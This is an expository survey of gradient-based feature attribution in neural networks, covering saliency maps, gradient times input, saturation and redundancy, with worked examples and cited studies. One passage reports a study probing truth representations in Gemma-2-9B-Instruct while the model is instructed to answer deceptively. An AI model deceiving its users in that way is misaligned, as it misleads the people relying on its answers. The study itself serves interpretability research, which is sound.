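# What gradient-based explanations of neural networks show and what they miss

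## What a gradient measures and what "important" can mean

Gradient-based explanations are methods for estimating which parts of an input a neural network's output depends on. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The weights are hard to interpret directly, so researchers compute how fast the output would change if each part of the input changed a little. These methods became popular in the 2010s and remain so, largely because they take little computation. One extra pass through the network gives a score for every pixel of an image or every word of a text. People usually call these scores "feature importance", a term less precise than the computation behind them.

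Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the network is simply a function $f$. It takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one or more numbers. Each $x_i$ is a feature, such as the brightness of a pixel or a patient's age. A classifier returns one raw score per class, the logit $z_c$, which can take any value. A function called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

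$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

It matters which of the two one differentiates. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities alone, because the extra factor cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, drew an awkward consequence from this. Take a network and add any function of the input to all of its logits at once. Every prediction stays as it was, yet the gradient of each logit now includes the gradient of the added function, which can be anything at all. So the gradients of a logit can be arbitrary even in a network that generalises perfectly. The difference between two logits escapes the problem, and so does a probability, but probabilities have a drawback of their own. The derivative of $p_c$ is

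$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right),$$

and the bracket goes to zero as $p_c$ approaches 1, so a very confident classifier can have almost no gradient left in its probabilities while its logits still respond.

The symbol $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the partial derivative. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, a university lecture on these methods, define it for this purpose as a limit:

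$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{f(x + \epsilon\, e_i) - f(x)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $e_i$ is a step in feature $i$ alone. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per feature, and each is that feature's sensitivity. A sensitivity applies to one input and may be quite different at another. It also has units, output per unit of the feature, so recording height in metres instead of centimetres makes the sensitivity to height a hundred times larger without changing any prediction.

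All this takes little computation because training already uses the same method, backpropagation. In training, it works backwards through the layers to find how the error depends on each weight. To explain a network, one continues the calculation to the inputs and leaves the weights unchanged. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that meteorologists have long computed the same quantity for their physical models and call it adjoint sensitivity.

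### From a slope to an estimated effect

In 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman computed the gradient of a class score with respect to an image and displayed the result as a picture, called a saliency map. The map normally shows the absolute value of each derivative (for a colour image, the sum or the maximum over the colour channels), so the bright pixels are those where a slight change would move the class score most. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the map can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

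A few years later Shrikumar and colleagues multiplied each derivative by the value of the feature itself. According to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, the original purpose was to make the maps look sharper. There is a better reason for it. Close to $x$, a smooth function nearly coincides with its tangent:

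$$f(x') \approx f(x) + \sum_i (x'_i - x_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

This is the first-order approximation, and both methods rest on it. A saliency map uses only the slopes. Gradient times input also uses the feature's value, and the product $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$ estimates how much the output would fall if feature $i$ were set to zero and the other features stayed the same. Setting the feature to zero and rerunning the network is called an ablation, so gradient times input estimates the result of an ablation without running it. Zero is the baseline here, the value that represents the feature being absent.

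How good a forecast? Ancona and colleagues give an identity that settles what the error consists of. The true effect of setting one feature to zero equals

$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x_{[x_i = \alpha x_i]}\big)\, d\alpha,$$

that is, the feature's value times the average slope met on the way from zero to that value. Gradient times input uses the slope at the end of the journey in place of the average. In a linear model the two agree exactly. Anywhere else, the estimate is off by however unrepresentative the last slope happens to be (integrated gradients, a later method, averages slopes along a path for this reason).

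The choice of baseline needs as much care as the slope. With zero as the baseline, gradient times input gives a black pixel a score of exactly zero, however much its blackness matters to the classification. Preprocessing can also unintentionally change what zero means. Higgs and colleagues studied a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. In the raw coordinates, all zeros is a state off the system's long-run path. After the usual rescaling, all zeros is the average state, so the same formula estimates the effect of a different change.

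### The same derivative inside a language model

Gradients can be computed with respect to values inside a network as well as its inputs. A language model takes a text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and returns a logit for every token that could come next. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector. Words can't change in small increments, so a gradient with respect to a word is really a gradient with respect to its vector. Successive layers then update the vector at each position in the text.

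Information moves between positions mostly through attention heads, of which a large model has hundreds or thousands. At each position, a head computes an attention score for that position and every earlier one. The score is the dot product of a vector computed at the current position (the query) and a vector computed at the other position (the key), usually divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, computed at the same positions. Attention scores are related to attention weights as logits are to probabilities, so a weight already close to 1 hardly changes when its score increases.

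If $h$ is the number that a neuron or head produces, everything downstream is a function of $h$, and $\partial f/\partial h$ measures how much the output would change per unit of a small change in $h$. Backpropagation already computes these internal derivatives on its way to the input. Ablation also works on internal components, by replacing a component's value with a baseline before the rest of the network runs. One can therefore rank components by gradient and check the ranking by removing them, which is useful if it is clear what the ranking is meant to measure.

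### What "important" can mean

The model $f = 3a + 0.1b$ outputs 5 at $a = 0$, $b = 50$. Its gradients are 3 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, so a saliency map ranks $a$ first by a factor of thirty. Removing each feature in turn, by setting it to a baseline of zero, reverses the ranking. Removing $a$ changes nothing because $a$ is already zero, while removing $b$ takes the output from 5 to 0. The rankings differ even though the gradient is exactly correct and the model has no curves or interactions.

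Ancona and colleagues made the same point with an investment example. Their model predicts capital in ten years as $1.05$ times one investment plus $10$ times another. The second investment has the higher return per dollar. But if someone puts 10,000 dollars into the first and 100 into the second, the investments contribute 10,500 and 1,000 dollars, so most of the final capital comes from the one with the lower gradient. Which investment is "more important" depends on whether one is deciding where to put the next dollar or accounting for the total.

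Removal from zero is itself only one measure among several. Suppose that across a dataset $a$ averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, that $b$ averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that the two vary independently. Then the same model at the same input gives:

| Measure | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0.1 |
| Effect of removal, baseline zero | 0 | 5 |
| Effect of removal, baseline the dataset average | −3 | 0 |
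| Average contribution over the dataset, baseline zero | 3 | 5 |
| Share of the output's variance | 90% | 10% |

The last two rows depend on the dataset as much as on the model. If every case had $b = 50$, then $b$ would account for none of the variance but would still add 5 to every output.

In a linear model, the effect of removing two features together is the sum of their separate effects, so the table leaves it out. In a network, the joint effect can differ from that sum by almost any amount. If the output is the larger of two equal inputs, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both eliminates it. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes and measured how far the class score fell. The resulting map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. A feature's average contribution can also mean its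 contribution averaged over the different sets of other features that might be present, which is the idea behind Shapley values.

Statisticians often ask a different question, whether one could predict as well without the feature. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) classifies notions of importance by what would make a feature *un*important under each. One definition requires the feature to be independent of the outcome. Another requires it to add nothing once the other features are known. A third requires the best model trained without it to do as well as the best model trained with it. Even in very small examples, a feature can be unimportant by one definition and important by another. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Each coin is independent of the outcome, so it is unimportant by the first definition, but it is important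 by the other two because the outcome can be predicted only from both coins together.

Sensitivity to a feature is especially different from needing that feature to train a good model, because retraining lets the network find a substitute. *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2021) describes a program for a chess variant in which players cannot see the opponent's pieces. The paper checked the program's saliency scores by training the network 104 more times, each time without one input feature. Removing features with higher saliency tended to hurt performance more, but the correlation was slight. This result comes from one program and one game, though few tests of saliency have retrained the network separately for every feature.

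In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) propose another measure, under which a feature is important if knowing its value helps an observer predict the model's output. They compare it with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, on a model that predicts diabetes. For one person aged 30 with a glucose reading of 99, the model gives a probability of 0.235. Both methods rank glucose first, but age lowers the prediction under the new measure and raises it under SHAP. Both can be correct, because learning that someone is 30 is different from changing their age to 30 when age is correlated with other features.

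Finally, a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the network's internal values. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal values as a sum of features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by the gradient of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, while fewer than one would be expected by chance.

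Ablation separated the lists further. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number from the probe's list alone flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Much of what the probe reads therefore has little effect on the answer. However, alignment with the probe is the gradient of the probe's output with respect to a feature, and it ignores how active the feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the features they picked flipped 17.6 percent of answers, against 6.1 percent for the best-aligned features. Some of the gap therefore looks like the difference between $a$ and $b$ in the table, this time inside the probe.

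### What a gradient does and does not license

The relation between the two ideas comes in two halves. A sensitive feature may be important, and an important feature need not be sensitive.

A non-zero gradient proves that the function depends on a feature, at least near this input. If an auditor finds that a lender's model has a non-zero derivative with respect to an applicant's age, then age enters the calculation. But the gradient alone doesn't show how much age contributed to this applicant's score. The feature $a$, for example, has a slope of 3 but an effect of zero. For some purposes the slope is the right measure. Weather forecasters use sensitivities to decide where extra observations would help most, because they care about how small changes to the starting conditions affect the forecast.

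The other half causes more trouble in practice, because a blank region on a saliency map looks like a finding. Raskutti and colleagues reason that if the function doesn't depend on a feature anywhere, it doesn't depend on it near this input, and so the derivative here is zero. The converse is false, because a feature whose derivative is zero at one point can still matter a great deal a short distance away. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off, so the gradient is zero at an input where the feature has had its full effect. An auditor who finds a zero derivative for one applicant's age therefore can't conclude that the model ignores age.

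A gradient near zero means that a small enough change in the feature would barely affect the output, but it doesn't show how small the change must be. If the slope never changes by more than $M$ per unit of the feature, then the true effect of setting the feature to zero lies within $\tfrac{1}{2}Mx_i^2$ of gradient times input. This guarantee requires a value for $M$, which is seldom known, and it weakens with the square of the feature's distance from zero. For many networks no such $M$ exists. Their standard building block, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so the slope can jump.

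### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers objected to reading gradients as importance within a few years of the first saliency maps. Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) titled a section of *Gradients of Counterfactuals* "Gradients do not reflect feature importance". In a photograph that an image network classified as a camera, they found that most of the pixels with high gradients lay outside the camera. They noted that those pixels might have mattered to the network in some way that people would not expect, or the gradient might have been a poor measure of importance. A picture alone can't show which explanation is right.

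A year later, Ancona and colleagues called a method local if it describes the response to infinitesimal changes around an input, and global if it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. Elsewhere in the field, "global" usually means "over the whole dataset". Yeh and colleagues (2019) adopted the division in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* and advised comparing methods only within each kind. In the same year, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) showed in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that no saliency map can satisfy both a local notion of importance and a requirement that the scores account for the output. For example, a linear model's slopes are the same at every input while its output varies, so the slopes cannot add up to the output.

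Gradients measure sensitivity by definition, but whether they also find important features has to be tested. Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) tested this in *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?*, a workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and concluded that gradients do not necessarily do so. Their conclusion leaves open how often gradients fail to find important features and how large the errors are.

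A simulation in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) shows this mismatch. They generated data from $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise and trained a network on 2,000 cases. The gradients for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ were close to 1 in every case, regardless of the features' values. Gradient times input, by contrast, recovered the spread of the features' actual contributions relative to zero. Koenen and Wright therefore class plain gradients as "prediction-sensitive" methods and consider them unsuitable for dividing a prediction among its features.

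Applied work now makes the same distinction. Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025), in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, separate output sensitivity from attribution when explaining predictions of patient survival. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which applies networks to a problem in pure mathematics, warns that features with high local sensitivity often differ from those with high global relevance.

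Higgs and colleagues measured how much sensitivity and contribution differ in a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system almost perfectly on held-out data. They compared the scores that different methods gave the network at 500 points. The correlation between plain gradients and the group of methods that includes gradient times input was between −0.08 and 0.02 with signs kept, and at most 0.35 without them. Because the system's equations are known, they could also compute each quantity from the equations, which makes it possible to check whether poor training explains the low correlations. In magnitude, the network's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching quantity from the equations (except for one variant) and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other kind. Sensitivity and contribution were therefore different quantities in the system itself, and the network's derivatives gave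 a fair estimate of each.

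## Saturation: features whose effect has levelled off

A feature can raise the output a lot and then reach a point where increasing it further has no effect. Researchers call this saturation. The gradient there is close to zero because it measures how the output would respond to a small change in the feature, not how much the feature has already contributed.

### Three functions that level off

The one-variable example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* needs only a single ReLU. It is the function

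$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. At the baseline, $1 - x$ is 1, the ReLU passes it through, and the output is $1 - 1 = 0$. As $x$ rises, the output rises at the same rate until both reach 1. Past that point $1 - x$ is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and $f$ stays at 1 however large $x$ becomes. Moving from the baseline to the input has therefore raised the output by 1, and the slope at the input is exactly 0. Gradient times input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$, so multiplying by the feature's value doesn't help. One would have to lower $x$ by more than 1 before the output moved at all.

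A ReLU on its own never levels off as its input grows. The ceiling comes from the minus sign in front of the ReLU, which turns its flat side into a maximum. Any network with negative weights can have ceilings like this.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for scoring features, gives a smooth version, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, again with a baseline of 0. The output rises by $1 - e^{-5} \approx 0.993$ from the baseline, but the slope at $x = 1$ is $5e^{-5} \approx 0.034$. Gradient times input is therefore also about 0.034, roughly a thirtieth of the rise.

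Saturation can change the ranking of features because it shrinks some scores more than others. Gradient times input for this function is $5x e^{-5x}$, which grows until $x = 0.2$ and then shrinks, while the true effect keeps growing. Suppose a model passes two features through this function and adds the results, with one feature at 0.2 and the other at 1. Their true effects are 0.63 and 0.99, but the estimates are 0.37 and 0.03, so the stronger feature gets a much lower score.

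The third function, the sigmoid, is the last step in many two-class classifiers. It converts the network's single logit $z$ to a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at its steepest but only $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$ when the probability is 0.99, at a logit of about 4.6. If one feature supplies that entire logit, removing the feature lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.5, a drop of 0.49, but the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.046.

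Differentiating the logit instead removes this error. The estimated effect is then 4.6, which is exactly right as long as the logit is linear in the feature. (The complaint of Srinivas and Fleuret that logit gradients can be arbitrary doesn't apply here, because the single logit of a sigmoid amounts to the difference between two.)

But using logits removes only the last squashing step. By the chain rule, the gradient of a logit is a sum over routes through the network, with each route contributing the product of the slopes along it. A flat unit anywhere on a route makes that product zero. For example, let the logit be $z = 9.2 f(x) - 4.6$, where $f$ is the ReLU function above. At $x = 2$ the logit is 4.6 and its gradient is 0, but resetting $x$ to 0 would lower the logit to −4.6 and the probability from 0.99 to 0.01.

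### Scaling photographs up from black

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* first tested whether trained networks contain functions like these. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They took 30 random photographs and multiplied every pixel by a factor $\alpha$, from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original), while tracking the score of the class that ranked highest for the original.

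All thirty curves flattened, most of them by about $\alpha = 0.2$, even for photographs whose final probability was well below 1, which the softmax alone would not explain. The logits and the values inside the network flattened too. In the deepest layer examined, which has 50,176 neurons, the cosine distance between the values for the scaled image and those for the original was below 0.01 once $\alpha$ passed 0.6.

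The same paper used the photograph of a reflex camera in which most of the high-gradient pixels lay outside the camera. To find out whether those pixels mattered, the three researchers blanked out the areas to the left of the camera and above it. The score for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the high score didn't depend on the regions that the saliency map had highlighted. On the blanked image, most of the high-gradient pixels were still outside the camera.

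Scaling the photograph suggests why. At low $\alpha$, where the score was climbing, the largest gradients fell on the camera. Gradients in the area above it became relatively large only as $\alpha$ increased, when the score had almost stopped rising. The map at full intensity thus ranks pixels by their effect on the last small changes in the score. This is one image, chosen to illustrate the problem, but the paper reports that gradients often missed the relevant pixels in others.

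Saturation also appeared outside vision, to varying degrees. In a language model of the time (an LSTM, which reads text word by word), researchers scaled the vectors of ten input words and tracked the probability of the next word. All but one of 20 curves were flat by full scale. In one sentence, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53. The preceding word "more" had an attribution score of −0.0009 using the plain gradient and 0.66 using gradients accumulated along the scaling path. A network that predicts whether molecules bind to a target was much less saturated, with curves flattening only from a scale of about $\alpha = 0.9$.

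*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) repeated the measurement on 2,500 photographs instead of thirty, using the logits of three other networks. On average, the logit reached 90 percent of its total rise at $\alpha = 0.28$ in Inception-v3, 0.38 in ResNet-50 and 0.49 in VGG-19. Saturation therefore occurs in several designs, though on average it comes later than a fifth of full intensity. It can come earlier for individual images. In an example from *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023), the logit climbs from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path and then levels off.

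Miglani and colleagues also found something that complicates the usual account. Where the logit was flat, its gradient was still well above zero. This is possible because the slope of the curve is a sum over all the pixels:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\alpha x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)$$

The curve is flat whenever the positive and negative terms cancel, even when they are large. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, the average gradient did fall to nearly zero at high $\alpha$, but those were gradients of the probability, so the factor $p(1-p)$ probably accounts for part of the fall.

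A saliency map of a saturated logit therefore still contains nonzero gradients, but they largely offset one another and are a poorer guide to importance. Miglani and colleagues ranked pixels once by gradients from the steep part of the path and once by gradients from the flat part. They then removed pixels from the top and from the bottom of each ranking and measured how differently the output responded. By this measure, the ranking from the flat part did a little over half as well as the one from the steep part in all three networks.

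### Are dark images a fair test?

A photograph at a tenth of its normal brightness may be unlike anything in the training data. The steep part of the curve would then reflect how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, and it would be wrong to attribute the rise to the features of the original photograph. Sarpong and Commey describe the problem geometrically. The path starts outside the region where the data lie, so training has not constrained the gradients along that part of the path.

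*Gradients of Counterfactuals* addressed the objection that scaled inputs are unrealistic. For photographs, it argued that a network should tolerate changes in intensity because the training set presumably contains some dim images. Its answer for molecules was weaker, since a half-strength carbon atom does not exist. In that case, the paper speculated that scaling the input switches on one ReLU after another and so exercises every part of the network that contributes to the prediction.

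Vision researchers have tested part of this while studying contrast. *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner, 2018) tested eight networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs at eleven levels of contrast. Inception-V3 kept its accuracy down to 15 percent contrast, and three VGG networks largely kept theirs down to 40 percent. GoogLeNet, AlexNet and two ResNets lost accuracy quickly as contrast fell. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) also found that GoogLeNet's accuracy fell faster than people's. The GoogLeNet results raise doubts about the 2016 experiment, which used that design.

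The two kinds of fading are different, however. Multiplying by $\alpha$ darkens an image but preserves the ratio between any two pixels. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner mixed each photograph with mid-grey, which at 20 percent contrast puts every pixel value between 0.4 and 0.6 and makes edges faint. GoogLeNet's trouble with washed-out images doesn't show that it had trouble with dark ones. If it had, the scores in the 2016 experiment would very probably not have stayed level from $\alpha = 0.2$ upwards.

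The comparison is more direct for Inception-v3, because Miglani and colleagues also faded their illustrated example to grey. The logit had completed 90 percent of its rise by $\alpha = 0.28$, and the network's accuracy held up at contrasts as low as 15 percent, so the network can still classify most of the images in the flat stretch. The objection is stronger for ResNet-50, which also levelled off early but lost accuracy quickly at low contrast.

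A network's tolerance of faded images also depends on its training. *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that further training on low-contrast images largely restored the networks' accuracy on such images without reducing it at full contrast. The point at which a curve flattens therefore depends partly on the brightness and contrast of the training images, so 0.2 and 0.28 do not measure how saturated the individual features are.

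The objection casts doubt on the size of the effect that the gradient missed, because that size depends on the output at the baseline. It doesn't affect the gradient at the original photograph, which is an ordinary input.

### Do gradients fade as a network learns?

GoogLeNet was accurate despite being saturated, which is surprising because networks learn by following gradients and researchers already knew that saturated units hinder learning. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* proposed that the gradients of important features are large enough to learn from early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well. By then the input lies far from the decision boundary, the border at which the predicted class changes. The paper did not test this hypothesis.

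The best evidence against it comes from Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. They tracked the norm of the input gradient during training, which measures the overall size of the derivatives of all the network's outputs. The largest norm on any training example grew by a factor of 63 over the course of training in a small network trained on a simplified digit-recognition task, and by a factor of 40 in a much wider network. The norm also grew on ImageNet, in both ResNet50 and a vision transformer, a newer design based on attention. In ResNet50 the average norm was still rising over the last 30 of 90 passes through the data.

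Part of this growth could come from the scale of the logits. Even when every answer is right, training can still lower the usual loss, cross-entropy, by making the logits larger, and larger logits bring larger gradients. But Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with a squared-error loss, which gives the outputs fixed targets, so scale is unlikely to explain all of it.

Growing logit gradients can coexist with fading probability gradients. Take a classifier with one feature, $z = wx$, at $x = 1$, and let training increase the weight $w$:

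| Weight $w$ | Probability | Gradient of the logit | Gradient of the probability | Drop in probability if $x$ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 5 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.49995 |

The logit gradient rises tenfold, so its overall trend is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The probability gradient rises slightly and then falls sharply, even though the feature's effect on the probability keeps growing. For probabilities, the hypothesis is almost a matter of arithmetic once a network becomes confident.

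Neither result shows what happens to the important features, because a norm combines every pixel and every class into one number. Khromov and Singh's smallest experiment does give the hypothesis some support. They trained a network to separate three overlapping clusters of points, and the gradient was largest near the decision boundary. Training could therefore make the network's output steeper near the boundary while leaving it comparatively flat further away.

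*Gradient Starvation* (2020) documents a related fading during training. Under cross-entropy, once a network has learned one feature well enough to classify an example, that example contributes little to further training. In one demonstration, shifting the data points slightly made two classes separable along the horizontal axis alone, and the network then ignored the vertical axis. The fading gradients are those of the loss with respect to the weights, so this result parallels the hypothesis but doesn't test it.

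A direct test would record, at several stages of training, both the gradient of a feature and the effect of removing it. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) does part of this by tracking the saliency of a small network that classifies curves from number theory using one input per prime number. After one pass through the data, the saliency map was noise. It then became smooth, and its weight moved towards the smaller primes, where the two classes differ most. But the paper rescales every map to its own maximum, which would hide any overall decline in the gradients. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) lists how a network's greatest sensitivity changes during training as an open problem.

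### Hidden units and recent models

Components inside a network can saturate just as inputs do. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) imagine a network that doubles its input to get $y = 2x$ and then caps the result at 1. At $x = 1$, the hidden value $y$ is 2, the output is 1, and the gradient with respect to $y$ is zero, yet setting $y$ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

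Saturation did less damage in a real network than this example suggests. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters from GoogLeNet one at a time, a filter being a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Over 100 images, the resulting drop in the logit had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation, the internal counterpart of gradient times input. For their own method, which averages over a path, the correlation was 0.79. They caution that removing one filter at a time is close to taking a gradient, so the test favours gradients. They also tested each measure only on the ten filters per image that it ranked highest. Still, 0.92 is high for an estimate that saturation should make unreliable. Perhaps removing one filter out of 5,484 is usually too small a change to alter the slope much.

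Recent work on language models still treats saturation as a problem. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that smooth units such as the GELU, a rounded relative of the ReLU, have nearly flat regions where gradients are tiny but not zero. At an input of −3, for instance, the slope of a GELU is about −0.01. The paper's main example is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ with both features at zero. The gradient there is zero because the features haven't yet reached the threshold at which they start to affect the output, whereas in saturation it is zero because their effect has levelled off, and the gradient alone can't distinguish the two cases.

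*GrAInS* (2025) compared ways of finding the most influential tokens in language models and in models that also take images. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, partly to avoid saturation, gave more reliable scores than plain gradients or gradients averaged over small random disturbances of the input. This would be expected if saturation were part of the problem, because small disturbances mostly stay inside a flat region, whereas a path from a baseline can leave it. The comparison doesn't show how flat the models' outputs were, and attention weights already close to 1 are another source of saturation in language models.

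## Redundancy: features that can stand in for one another

In a saturated model, the gradient with respect to a feature can be zero, but removing the feature still shows what it contributed. This test fails when two features can each produce the output without the other, because removing only one leaves the output unchanged.

### Two sufficient features

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew a small network that computes

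$$f(a, b) = \min(1,\ a + b).$$

The output equals the sum of the two features, $a$ and $b$, until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. Suppose both features are 1 and their baseline values are 0. The sum is then 2, so a small change in either feature leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are 0. Setting either feature alone to 0 lowers the sum to 1, and the output is still 1. Setting both to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

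So a large change to one feature misses its importance here just as a small one does. Nor does it help to make a small change to both features at once, because for very small changes the joint effect is simply the sum of the separate effects, in this case 0 + 0. The change has to be large and it has to involve both features. (Integrated gradients and Shapley values, which do look at such changes, give each feature a score of 0.5.)

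Redundancy can also be partial. At $a = b = 0.6$ the gradients are again 0, but removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0.6. The two separate drops of 0.4 add up to 0.8, compared with a total effect of 1, so an ablation study would detect both features but slightly underestimate their combined effect. Most networks are probably closer to this case than to exact redundancy.

### Overdetermination

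Philosophers call this problem overdetermination, and they knew about it long before anyone ablated a neural network. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. This definition has a problem when two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either bullet would kill him. If one soldier had held fire, the prisoner would still have died, so his death depends on neither shot, although the shots killed him.

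Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research adopted Lewis's test along with its flaw, which he illustrates with two children throwing rocks at the same bottle. Researchers apply Lewis's second condition to a network when they remove a component and check whether the output changes. A component with a working duplicate fails this condition because the duplicate preserves the output.

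Mueller also claims that these misses are systematic. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, a researcher who removes one component at a time will miss particular kinds of mechanism, which is worse than missing a few at random. He imagines a neuron that responds to geographical terms and another that responds to political terms, both of which push a third neuron towards predicting the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, the two may look interchangeable, and removing one at a time would reveal neither. A more varied set could distinguish them.

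Redundant components can still be missed when effects come in degrees, rather than being all-or-nothing as in Lewis's definition. Mueller argues that the measured effect of a redundant component can be very small, and that researchers usually apply a cut-off at the end. A cut-off of 0.5 would remove both features in the partial example above.

He also concedes that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so ablation can measure each one's contribution. This weakens the argument considerably, as does the lack of examples: as of 2024, he knew of no demonstration in a large language model of components that were active together and each sufficient to produce the output alone.

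Searching over sets of components would solve the problem in principle, but there are too many sets to search. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples.

### Putting features back

A remedy that takes less computation is to reverse the test, starting with the features absent and restoring them one at a time. For $\min(1, a+b)$, restoring either feature from a baseline of (0, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1.

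Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work this out for circuits, the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour. They describe circuits as combinations of logic gates. In an OR gate either input is enough, in an AND gate both are necessary, and in what they call an ADDER gate the inputs contribute separately. Simple formulas for the three gates give these results for each feature:

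| Gate | Gradient at (1, 1) | Drop if one is removed | Drop if both are removed | Gradient at (0, 0) | Rise if one is restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: $\min(1, a+b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND: $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER: $a+b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In a language model, "absent" usually means that a component has the value it takes on a slightly altered text. Researchers can run the original text and patch in values from the altered one, or do the reverse. According to Chen and colleagues, gradient methods applied to the original run find none of the connections in an OR gate. On the altered run, the methods find all the connections in an OR gate but none in an AND gate. Using both runs reveals both kinds of gate, and comparing the results tells them apart. Mueller also recommends using both runs.

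A common alternative is to delete connections one at a time, keeping each deletion that does no harm. For an OR gate with inputs $a$ and $b$, this search finds only one of the inputs. It keeps whichever one it tries to delete second, because deleting both would ruin the output. Chen and colleagues cite this kind of incompleteness as one reason the same method can return different circuits on different runs.

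### Duplicate positions in attention

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) found OR gates in the softmax inside each attention head, where every current language model has them. Here $a_j$ is a head's attention score on position $j$, and $s_j$ is the resulting attention weight.

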